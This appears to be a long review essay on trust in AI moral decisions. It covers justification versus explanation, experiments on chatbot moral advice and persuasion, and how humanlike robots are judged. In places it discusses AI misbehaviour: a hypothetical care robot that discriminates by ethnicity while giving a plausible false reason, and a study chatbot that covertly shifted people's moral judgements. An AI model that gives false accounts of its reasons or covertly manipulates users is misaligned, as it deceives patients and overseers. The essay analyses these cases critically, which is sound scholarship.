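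1. People can reasonably trust things they do not understand. Nobody fully knows how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials, regulators and doctors.
2. Understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. Imagine a simple, fair program for allocating donor organs, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood it would trust it less.
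3. An effective explanation must give the motivating reason, and complex models do not make theirs available. Common tools fit a simple model to one decision after the fact. They might tell a rejected loan applicant that a higher income would have helped, but the simple model that fits this applicant would not fit the next one.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can work out without knowing what happened inside the model.
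5. Normative reasons are what matter in judging a decision. A judge who hears an appeal asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what secretly moved the trial judge.

They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The people affected by its decisions have a claim to a justification, not to an explanation.

The paracetamol example establishes the first premise, but it is an easier case than most ethical decisions. Researchers can test whether a drug relieves pain by asking patients. A hospital could similarly check how many of the refusals the care robot reported were in fact dangerous. But no trial can determine whether those dangers were serious enough to justify breaking a confidence, because that is a moral question. Babic and colleagues therefore require justifiability as well as reliability.

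The comparison with appeals has a drawback for the care robot. Babic and colleagues note that American appeal courts usually accept the trial court's findings of fact. A reviewer who did the same would accept the robot's finding that the missed dose was dangerous and approve the disclosure. But the patient, who took the tablet an hour earlier, is disputing that finding. To address the complaint, the reviewer would have to examine the evidential reasoner, which means asking for an explanation of at least part of the decision.

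Babic and colleagues also doubt that machines should write their own justifications, because facts alone cannot settle which moral principle should take priority. In their scheme, people do the moral reasoning. For a patient who wants a kidney, they might compare the patient's need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life with those of others in the queue. The hospital would therefore have to tell our patient why disclosure was right, whereas in the experiments the machine gave its own account.

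### A right act for a bad reason

A hard test for this argument is a system that does the right thing for a bad reason. Suppose the care robot relies on a learned model instead of a written policy. The model has learned from years of hospital records to report refusals by patients from one ethnic group and ignore refusals by everyone else. A patient from that group refuses a dose that is dangerous to miss, and the robot tells the nurse.

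The hospital can truthfully justify this act, since the danger to the patient was a reason to tell the nurse, regardless of what went on inside the robot. Babic and colleagues separate motive from justification with the case of John, who gives blood to find out whether he has caught a disease, because that is easier than going to his doctor for a test. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. The robot's act, unlike John's, has a good justification despite a bad motivating reason.

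The argument seems right for judging the single act, because the nurse needed to know and the patient is safer. It works less well for deciding whether to trust the robot tomorrow. If a patient from another group then refuses an equally dangerous dose and the robot stays silent, anyone who used yesterday's justification to predict its behaviour would be badly mistaken.

Babic and colleagues could reply that such a robot is unreliable and so was never a candidate for trust. That is fair, but trust then depends on how the hospital establishes reliability. If all the patients in a trial came from the favoured group, the robot would appear reliable. To catch the fault, testers need cases in which danger and ethnicity would lead to different decisions, and they will think of including these only if they suspect that ethnicity is involved. An explanation of the robot's decisions would give them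 reason to suspect it.

A review of many decisions might also expose the fault, and Babic and colleagues recommend reviewing results this way. In one of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as White patients. The White patients may be sicker, in which case the rule would still be justified. Or the hospital's measure of sickness may miss illness in Black patients, which could well undermine the justification. The hospital must therefore find out what caused this result before it can say whether the rule is justified, though it need not open up a model to do so.

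They also suggest that society might want to keep race out of decisions about organs whatever the consequences. This rule restricts what can influence a decision, so nobody can confirm that a system obeys it just by checking that each result is defensible. Testers could change only the ethnicity in a patient's record and see whether the decision changes. They would be investigating the model's motivating reason without needing to understand its inner workings.

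In a footnote, Babic and colleagues concede that an appeal court would care about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. They call this an extreme exception, but it is hard to see why the exception should cover only bribes. Even if the bribed judge's written opinion is flawless, the losing side did not get a fair hearing, and the judge's other rulings are suspect. The same two complaints apply to the robot that sorts patients by ethnicity.

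Babic and colleagues' best answer is that machines differ from judges. People ask about each other's motives to decide whom to trust in future, but machines, on this view, generally have no readily discernible motives and are only useful or not. This is plausible for a very large learned model, but not true of a care robot with a written policy and a log, because an investigator can look up its motivating reason. They themselves favour simple, readable models where these perform well enough. Their argument therefore makes a good case for demanding justifications when explanations are unavailable, but a weaker one for doing without explanations that engineers could provide.

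The experiments on trust make the ethnicity case more worrying. If the robot says, "I told the nurse because missing that dose was dangerous," the patient will naturally take this as the reason it acted. The danger is a real normative reason for telling the nurse, but it isn't why the robot did so. Language models can easily produce sentences like this, whether or not the stated reason played any part in the decision. If Phillips and Malle are right about what restores trust, the false explanation may well restore the patient's.

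Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can use justifications to placate people, but they don't accept this as a reason to require justifications. A trust questionnaire would not distinguish a placated patient from one with good reason to trust. The hospital could at least avoid making a false claim about why the robot reported the missed dose by speaking for itself: "We think the nurse needed to know, because missing that dose was dangerous. We are still checking why the robot reported it."

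## Persuasion: the weight of reasons, source and wording

When the care robot says, "I told the nurse because missing that dose was dangerous," the patient may be persuaded by the reason, by the tone or length of the explanation, or by the fact that it comes from a robot. The danger is relevant to whether the robot acted well. But if confident, polished wording persuades the patient, the robot could have been just as persuasive when there was no danger. Moor's proposal that a robot could demonstrate its competence by giving persuasive justifications therefore works only if people are persuaded mainly by the reasons.

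### Advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested how much reasons contribute by giving 1,269 people moral advice with or without them. Everyone considered the bridge version of the trolley problem, in which pushing a stranger to his death would save five people. Before answering, they read a reply that ChatGPT had given to a similar question, which advised either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Half the versions included several sentences of argument, while the others kept only the sentence of advice. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". The table gives the percentage who then judged that pushing the stranger was right.

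| Supposed adviser | Argument included | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers did not detect that people were more likely to follow it when it came with an argument. People did find ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one.

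Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are unpleasant, that any advice offers a way out, and that people afterwards convince themselves the advice was sound. In support, they note that participants who followed advice that came with an argument found the same words more plausible when they believed ChatGPT had written them (4.31 against 3.79), although they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority. These participants may have compensated for their doubts about the adviser by thinking more highly of its advice.

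If this holds generally, moral advice would persuade people even without reasons, so a robot's success in convincing them would be no evidence that its reasons were good. Giving reasons would also do little to protect people from bad advice, since they would not be using the reasons to judge it.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. People who read the advice without reasons could still think of some, because the question mentioned saving five lives and most adults can work out what is wrong with pushing someone off a bridge. The missing sentences may have told them little they didn't know. A patient who has no idea what a tablet is for, however, would learn something from "missing it could cause a seizure". Nobody in the experiment read advice with a deliberately bad argument, so it also cannot show whether people would have noticed one.

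A Russian experiment found that people conformed more to a supposed AI's answers when it gave reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave people 18 dilemmas, and in 12 of them participants heard an answer that most people would reject. One group heard bare answers from the "AI", which was really a researcher playing recordings in a robotic voice. A second group heard it add one or two sentences of reasoning. A third group joined a video call with six people whom the researchers had told to give the same answer. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the group that heard reasons scored 1.23 and the group that heard bare answers scored 1.56, a large difference (d = 0.80). The group facing six people scored 1.12.

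The two experiments differ in many ways, and repetition may be one that matters. People may accept a single surprising verdict from a machine as wise, but after a dozen they might want to know the reasons. Even so, the Russian result doesn't show that people weighed the reasons they were given. A typical one was "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives." That sentence names a consideration, but it also makes the answer longer and sound more learned. Venerina and colleagues did not test whether an equally learned but irrelevant sentence would have worked just as well.

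### Who people think is speaking

Bigman and Gray found that people object to machines making moral decisions, but an early study suggested that people don't discount a machine's moral reasoning when they read it without being told about the machine. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was one of the best written by 68 philosophy students. Participants agreed more with GPT-4's passages and considered their author more intelligent, fair, virtuous and trustworthy. Only seven participants guessed that a machine was involved.

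The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80% of participants picked it out more than half the time. GPT-4's writing was therefore fairly recognisable, but people had still preferred it when they assumed that humans had written both passages.

For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected yes-or-no answers to 60 scenarios, each with a written justification, from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 generation. Another 153 people each read about 45 of these answers, roughly half from a machine. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, earning a small bonus when they were right, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. These readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the machine answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer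 one.

People agreed more with the human answers on questions with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. They agreed more with the AI's answers in the hardest dilemmas, where someone must do harm at close quarters, as in the bridge case. Yet in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written. These findings are compatible because people often guessed the source wrong and tended to attribute the answers they liked to humans.

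Both findings have other possible explanations. The preference for machine answers in hard dilemmas was statistically significant only for the newer model, which refused to do harm at close quarters more often than the human writers did. Since the agreement score combines verdict and justification, readers may have preferred that model's verdicts rather than its reasoning. As for the bias against AI, the researchers did not control who people believed had written each answer. People who disliked an answer may have concluded that a machine wrote it, so their disagreement could have caused the belief rather than resulted from it.

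The models are also long out of date, and Garcia and colleagues say that detection rates and preferences need retesting on newer ones. They expect the bias against supposed AI authors to last longer, because they attribute it to people favouring their own group, but that prediction needs testing too.

Researchers can avoid the problem of cause and effect by running an experiment in which they control what people know about the source. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters, using one of Appiah's replies as a model for style, and divided 642 people into three groups.

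One group saw only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. A second group read both replies, labelled by source, and preferred the AI's for 46.8%. A third group read the same replies without labels and preferred the AI's for 53.7%.

The rise from 27% to 47% could reflect a change in the question as well as reluctance fading once people can see how good the advice is. The first group chose an adviser, while the others chose the more useful of two replies. Someone could find the AI's reply more useful and still want to hear from a person. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the comparison between labelled and unlabelled replies as the clean one. In that comparison, labelling reduced preference for the AI's reply by about seven percentage points (p = 0.005).

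Even this effect may not be purely aversion to AI, since the labels also identified the human expert. People rated each reply's usefulness on a seven-point scale. In the study's statistical model, labelling lowered the AI's average rating by about 0.15 points, which was not a significant change, and raised the expert's by about 0.24. The AI seems to have lost ground at least partly because people rated the expert's replies higher when they knew an expert had written them.

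How much people mind an AI also depends on its job. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered an AI that would either make moral decisions or check that others followed moral rules. Their average preference for the AI was 34.5 for deciding and 46.9 for checking. Those asked about checking were also more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%). A patient might therefore welcome a robot that checks whether staff keep patients' secrets but object to one that decides when to reveal them.

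These participants did not know the adviser, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with one for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet was then given five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with six million deaths in total, to saving the soldiers and losing the civilians, with four million deaths.

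After making a choice, the cadets received a written recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths. Of the 41 with a robot adviser, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 ended up with their original answer. The results show no sign that the robot was less influential than the human, but with so few cadets, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

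Cadets advised by the robot followed its advice about as readily as cadets advised by a person, though several said they distrusted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Their explanations also changed with the advice. In the robot group, 49% appealed to the total number of deaths after the first recommendation and only 22% after the second, while appeals to protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Tossell and colleagues think that the advice changed how cadets weighed these considerations, and note that very few said they were simply following their adviser. But if Krügel and colleagues are right, people who follow advice will sincerely cite such considerations anyway, so we can't tell from the explanations whether the advice changed the cadets' reasoning. It would have helped to include an adviser who recommended an option without mentioning whose deaths it would reduce.

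### Wording, length and tone

GPT-4's style may partly explain its success with the American adults. Its passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, because Aharoni and colleagues capped the length of its answers but chose not to match the two exactly. When they asked participants how the human and computer passages differed, 70% mentioned length and 70% mentioned word choice. These answers concern how people identified the computer's passages, not why they had preferred them, but longer answers can also seem more thoughtful. The researchers add that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means.

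Garcia and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording by having GPT-3.5 rewrite an older model's justifications to sound more human, in under 120 characters and with occasional spelling mistakes. They showed the results to 77 new readers, whose accuracy in detecting the machine's text fell below 60% in the hardest dilemmas. The machine's advantage in those dilemmas also disappeared, which the researchers take as a sign that linguistic quality affects how acceptable a judgement seems.

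That conclusion is shaky because the older model's advantage was not statistically significant to begin with. The rewriting also changed more than the style, since shortening a paragraph to one short sentence usually means dropping some of the reasons.

Other parts of the same study suggest that surface features matter less than this. The abstract lists length, typing errors and first-person pronouns among the influences on both detection and agreement. In the detailed results, these features affected whom readers took to be the author but had no significant effect on agreement, with one exception in the rewritten texts. Some words closer to the substance did predict agreement, and readers tended to disagree with justifications that used cost-benefit vocabulary.

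Concrete wording may also help. In four of the newspaper dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice preferred the AI less than people who had not. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these dilemmas were less emotional, including one about moving unattended beach gear, and that Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This observation covers only four dilemmas, but it suggests that the care robot would do better to mention a seizure than "harm minimisation".

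*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested tone by itself. They had 447 people in China chat about stress for about six minutes with a bot that was either warm, using expressions of sympathy and emojis, or formal and efficient. The bot then gave a scripted answer to a moral dilemma. Tone alone made little difference to how capable of moral choice or feeling people thought the bot was, but it mattered whether the tone suited the situation. When no lives were at stake, people tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they credited the formal bot with more capacity for moral choice and feeling, particularly when it recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one.

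A pleasant chat about stress is not evidence of whether a bot's answer to a later dilemma is right, so it is a fairly clear case of a cue unrelated to the reasons. The chat affected people's opinion of the adviser, but the experiment did not measure whether they took the advice. Nor did a survey of 758 people in Liew, Tan and colleagues' *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026). People who found chatbots more likeable and intelligent also considered them more moral, but they may like chatbots partly because they think them moral.

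### Changes of mind that last

The cadets abandoned their new positions when their adviser recommended the opposite. In two experiments from 2026, people who had talked with a chatbot kept their new views for at least two weeks, though nobody tried to talk them out of those views during that time.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral argument. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19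 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings for the other four acts hardly changed.

The persuasive bot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings tend to drift the same way when people repeat them, but the researchers say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the changes.

Participants rated the two bots as equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because the other bot had no moral case to make and participants may have understood "convincing" differently when rating it. In the bridge experiment, arguments made advice seem more plausible but did not make it more influential. Together, these results suggest that how convincing people find a message is a poor guide to how much it influences them, which is a problem for researchers who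 measure persuasion by asking.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the bots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Those who talked to the rule-based bot became more inclined to reject harmful acts on principle, and those who talked to the consequence-based bot became more inclined to choose the best overall outcome. Both changes were still present after two weeks, at about the same size or smaller.

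The researchers infer that people had internalised the bots' arguments, but because the dilemmas were the same each time, people may simply have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, makes memory a less likely explanation. The rule-based bot's influence on people's moral outlook was associated with less support for new policies that the bot had never discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The consequence-based bot had no comparable effect. People's broader moral outlook therefore seems to have changed after talking to the rule-based bot, at least immediately after the conversation.

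Neither experiment included a chatbot that talked with people for just as long and pushed its verdicts without giving reasons. The arguments may have persuaded people, but so may twenty rounds of polite, fluent conversation with a chatbot that always favored the same side.

### Telling reasons from cues

Someone is persuaded by a good reason if the reason supports the conclusion and they would not have accepted that conclusion, on the same occasion, from a message that gave a bad reason instead. They are persuaded by a cue, such as the message's length, its polish or the speaker's manner, if the cue would have persuaded them whatever the message said. Most persuasion probably involves some of both.

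The source of a message is harder to classify, because it can be evidence for what the message says. If a nurse says that missing a tablet is dangerous, her training is a good reason to believe her. Similarly, a patient who knows that the robot's evidential reasoner makes mistakes has a good reason to doubt the robot. Medical or technical expertise matters less to whether preventing danger is more important than keeping a confidence. A patient who accepts a moral ranking only because a nurse or a machine stated it has not been given a reason for it.

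None of these experiments varied the quality of the reasons while holding everything else constant. A test that did so could use the refused dose, because the facts of the case largely determine which reasons are good. Participants would read about the refusal and say whether the robot should tell the nurse. They would then read a message recommending that it should, in one of three versions:

- **Good reason:** "Missing this tablet could cause a seizure tonight."
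- **Poor reason:** "This tablet is the last one on tonight's round."
- **No reason:** the recommendation alone.

The researchers would assure everyone that any facts in the message were correct, so the poor reason would be true but irrelevant. They would also randomly vary whether the message came from the robot or a nurse, and whether its wording was plain or polished, keeping the meaning the same and the length nearly so. This would make twelve groups. A thirteenth would read no message, to show how many people change their minds without one.

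Sensitivity to reasons would be the difference in agreement between people who read the good reason and people who read the poor one, with the same source and wording. The influence of source or wording would be the difference in agreement when only that one changed. If people mainly want a way out of the dilemma, the good reason, the poor reason and the bare recommendation should all persuade about equally well. If people respond to the quality of the reasons, the good one should persuade many people and the poor one few more than the bare recommendation. The worst result would be that polished wording helps the poor reason much more than the good one, because fluent machines would then be making people less able to tell good reasons from poor ones.

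A second stage would check whether people's conclusion still depended on the reason. Half of the people who had read the good reason would learn that the patient had taken the same tablet an hour earlier, so there had been no danger. The rest would learn of an error that didn't matter, such as the wrong room number. Both groups would learn that the robot or the nurse had made a mistake, but only the first would lose its reason for telling the nurse. If the danger had persuaded them, many more people should change their minds in the first group than in the second. Some might keep their answer to seem consistent, so the test would tend to underestimate the influence of reasons.

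The design is less useful for the moral ranking itself, since researchers cannot mark participants wrong for disagreeing that harm outweighs privacy. They could still check whether an argument about harm persuades people less when the refused tablet is only a vitamin pill. Anyone it persuades just as strongly is probably responding to something other than the harm.

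## Resemblance to human reasoning and its effect on trust

Some designers want robots to justify their actions much as people do. Whether this would make people trust robots more depends partly on how the justifications resemble human ones. A justification can cite a moral principle that people commonly hold, such as "breaking a confidence is wrong". It can explain an action in terms of beliefs, goals and reasons, as people do, as in "I thought missing this dose was dangerous, and I wanted to keep you safe." It can also imply that the speaker has lived a human life, as in "My aunt skipped this tablet and ended up in hospital." The robot's appearance is a separate factor, because it stays the same whatever the robot says.

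### Refusing to sacrifice one for many

Most of the evidence about principles comes from dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, tend to favour the killing, while deontologists think the duty not to kill can forbid it. In the bridge dilemma, pushing a man to his death would save five others. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found in 2016 that people considered those who refused to push him more trustworthy than those who would, and also trusted the refusers more in an economic game. Several independent groups have since found the same preference.

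*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reviews two explanations for why people distrust utilitarians. One is that refusing to kill suggests a commitment to other people, which is valuable in a friend or partner. In support of this, distrust fell when utilitarians said that the decision had been very difficult. The other is that people find utilitarians hard to predict. In one study, the difference in moral judgements disappeared once the researchers made utilitarians seem more predictable. The explanations have different implications for machines, because a program that calculates consequences can be perfectly predictable but would struggle to convince anyone that it had found a decision difficult.

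Myers and Everett then ran four studies of their own in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 people read advice from two advisers, both human or both AI. Human and AI advisers gave the same justifications, appealing to the greater good or to the principle that "killing people is just wrong". People trusted the AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice (p < 0.001). They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than those who opposed the killing when it was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. They trusted the utilitarians more when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas into another room, largely because they agreed with the advice. Once the researchers allowed for agreement, people trusted the advisers who opposed the killing more in both kinds of dilemma.

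The second study, with 1,030 people, added choices between helping strangers and helping someone close, such as building houses for charity or staying with a lonely mother after her operation. People again trusted the utilitarian advisers less, but in these choices, whether they agreed with the advice explained the whole difference. In dilemmas about killing, agreement did not fully explain the loss of trust, and the unexplained part was larger for human advisers than for AI ones (p = 0.019).

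This may be because people expect machines to calculate. Participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice, and they tended to trust advisers less when the advice surprised them. An AI that refuses to kill could therefore gain trust for its principle but lose some by surprising people, though in this study the advisers that refused were still trusted more overall. Banks and Koban found a milder reaction to an unexpected principle when they put people in a room with their android. Participants who would have explained its behaviour by a different rule from the one it stated preferred to keep further away from it, but they did not trust it significantly less.

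In the last of Myers and Everett's studies, 377 people assessed four advisers without knowing that any of them might be an AI. The advisers judged whether a man should kill a colleague to stop a bomb from killing five others. One always said no and another always said yes. A third said yes only when the number of people saved rose to about 1,000, and the fourth said yes only when the man became a woman. People most trusted the adviser who always said no, even more than the one whose answer depended on the number of lives, and least trusted the one whose answer depended on gender.

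The researchers then revealed that at least one adviser was an AI and asked people to guess. People most often picked the constant utilitarian as the AI (48.5%) and the constant refuser, the adviser they had trusted most, as the human (38.2%). But they had rated the advisers' trustworthiness before anyone mentioned AI, so they can't have preferred the refuser for seeming human rather than machine. They seem to have liked the principle itself, or the character it suggested.

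This is a reason to choose a robot's principles carefully, but not to make it imitate people in general. It also applies only loosely to the refused dose, because the care robot overrides the patient's wishes for the patient's own good. A robot that reported refusals so that nurses had more time for sicker patients would be closer to the advisers who recommended a sacrifice. People may also give a machine less credit than a person for following a good principle. In the first two studies, people who agreed with an adviser were less confident that they would agree next time if the adviser was an AI rather than a human, as if the AI had been right by luck.

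### Whether people hold robots to human norms

A robot that reasons like a person may give people the wrong kind of reason for its decisions if they want machines to follow a different morality from humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare moral judgements about humans and robots in the same dilemma. In two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected robots more than humans to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed robots more than humans for failing to do so.

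Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three more studies with further evidence that people blame robots and humans differently. People blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one to save them, but blamed a human more for the sacrifice. When shown pictures, people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing but judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person, according to Wächter and Lindner's summary of this work in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*.

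The finding that people blame robots and humans differently has held up better than the idea that they apply a separate morality to robots. In a dilemma about national security, people seem to apply the same norms to artificial and human decision-makers but blame them to different degrees, probably because they accept different justifications from each. For example, people may sympathize with a human who can't bring himself to kill one person to save four, but think a robot that does nothing has failed.

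Even the difference in blame varies between experiments. The third experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* presented both the ordinary trolley problem and the bridge version. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people blamed the AI more than the human in the ordinary version and considered its conduct less permissible, but judged the two alike in the bridge version. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such difference. Their participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, human or machine.

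These results are compatible with Myers and Everett's finding that people expect AI to be utilitarian, because people can expect this without wanting it. One military cadet in the study by Tossell and colleagues expected the robot adviser to focus on outcomes and held that against it, complaining that it "does not know moral correctness" and "only sees the end goal".

Suppose the care robot keeps the refusal private and the patient collapses. The early findings suggest that people might forgive a nurse who had kept quiet out of respect for the patient's wishes, but might not forgive the robot for doing so for the same reason. Malle's dilemmas involve deaths on a much larger scale, so researchers would have to test this on a ward case before a hospital relied on it.

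### Beliefs, goals and reasons

A BDI agent's explanations can use "I believed" and "I wanted" fairly accurately, because its program contains beliefs and goals. There is little direct evidence on whether this wording increases trust, but some experiments show that it could change how people judge the machine.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If that is right, a robot's statement of its good intentions may count for less than a nurse's. The paper adds an experiment on how much agency (roughly, the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel) people see in machines. People judged machines more as they judge humans when they thought the machines had more agency, but not when they thought they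 had more experience. An explanation that cites a robot's beliefs and goals presents it as an agent, so it might lead people to take the robot's intentions more seriously, even if the robot claims no feelings.

Being judged like a human has disadvantages too. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* compares stories that refer to a robot's or person's mental states with stories that don't. When the stories included mental states, people thought the human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, and considered the bad ones more intentional. Without those references, people gave both robots and humans more praise and saw their actions as more intentional when the consequences were good. The researchers suggest that people interpret behaviour charitably unless the story mentions a guilty state of mind. They also reworded the question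 about responsibility, so the change in the stories may not fully explain the different results.

The care robot's explanation could easily imply a guilty state of mind by accident. "I knew you wanted this kept private, but I told the nurse anyway" is accurate and sounds very human, but a patient could hear it as an admission of callousness. The patient is more likely to accept the same decision if the robot says, "I told the nurse because missing this dose could cause a seizure," although the robot should still admit the loss of privacy if asked.

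A robot's stated goal also has to fit what it is free to do. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes research by Lyons and colleagues in which a robot benefited most from expressing benevolent intentions when it had the most freedom to act on them. The paper gives the example of a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then passes by because it must follow a programmed route. A care robot that automatically reports every refusal would have a similar problem if it told the patient, "I thought hard about whether to tell her."

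### A life the robot has not had

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, examined a reason that makes sense only if the speaker has a human life. They analysed answers from 292 Americans who had seen a picture of either a man or a small humanoid robot holding a container of cookies. The speaker said it had been eating with friends, some cookies were left over, and the participant could have one. In half the versions, the speaker also offered $2 for eating the cookie. Earlier studies found that people respond to such generosity by imagining hidden motives or risks, called "phantom costs".

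On a seven-point scale, people rated the claim about eating cookies with friends 5.45 for plausibility when it came from the man and 2.75 when it came from the robot, a very large difference (d = 1.81). The more plausible people found the claim, the more they trusted the speaker (β = 0.50, p = 0.006), the less suspicious they were of the speaker's intentions, and the more willing they were to eat the cookie. The link between plausibility and suspicion was stronger for the robot than for the man.

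Participants who doubted the story trusted the speaker less, but this does not quite show that the robot lost trust by telling an implausible story. People rated the robot's moral trustworthiness no lower than the man's, and they considered the robot more competent and reliable. Some participants may have doubted the story because they already distrusted robots. They were also asked about plausibility after deciding whether to eat the cookie, so those who had accepted one may have been inclined to believe the story. Lebrun and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility without manipulating it and did not measure trust before the offer. A useful comparison would have been a robot with a more plausible story, such as that the cookies were left over from a staff party.

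A humanlike backstory can also improve people's opinion of a robot. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave people backstories describing the capabilities of robots and humans that had done something wrong. People credited robots with more moral knowledge when the backstory gave them emotional capacities. But the experimenters supplied these backstories, and people may be less willing to believe a robot's own account of itself. Greater moral knowledge also doesn't necessarily make a robot seem more trustworthy, since one that knowingly does wrong might seem worse.

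Giving a machine a personal history may also affect who gets the blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports a study of real cases, such as software that labelled photographs in a racist way. The researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. People who saw the AI as having a more humanlike mind tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they tended to assign less to the company. A care robot that talks about its family might therefore divert complaints from the manufacturer, which is a good reason for a hospital to forbid such talk.

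### A humanlike face

People generally like robots more the more human they look, but a robot that looks almost human can seem eerie, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues at the University of Helsinki tested whether the effect extends to moral judgement by asking people to evaluate identical choices made by humans and by robots of varying eeriness. People judged the choices of very humanlike robots to be less ethical. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* quotes the researchers asking whether designers should make robots look human at all if a robot's appearance changes how moral its actions seem.

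In the follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people who saw the whole body condemned a utilitarian sacrifice less if the decision-maker was a human or a robot that did not look creepy. But they approved most highly of the creepy robots when these did nothing. After the researchers accounted for expectations, the creepiest robot was the only decision-maker whose sacrifice did not seem to surprise or disappoint people, perhaps because they had expected no better of it. These results only partly match the earlier ones, so a designer can't assume that an eerie face makes every decision look worse.

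"Humanlike" also covers several qualities that affect people differently. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026), 664 Americans imagined being offered a parking space, in some versions with an extra $10. The offer came from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro or from one of five robots, which ranged from one that hardly looks human to a lifelike copy of him. People were more suspicious of speakers that seemed more alive or more disturbing, and less suspicious of those that seemed more sociable or more rational and purposeful. A care robot could therefore have a friendly manner and sensible reasons without realistic skin. None of these studies varied the robot's face and its justification together, so they don't show whether a humanlike face makes a humanlike reason more believable.

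### When resemblance should help

The best argument for making a robot's reasons resemble human ones is that people have a lifetime of practice judging each other's reasons and very little judging a machine's. People trust both human and AI advisers who refuse to kill, and blame both for violating norms. Phillips and Malle found that justifications that appeal to norms, which people often give, repair trust in robots. People also judge machines more as they judge humans when the machines seem to have agency, and emotional backstories make robots seem to know more about morality. On this view, familiar reasons help people predict what the robot will do next, and a few strange remarks about cookies matter little.

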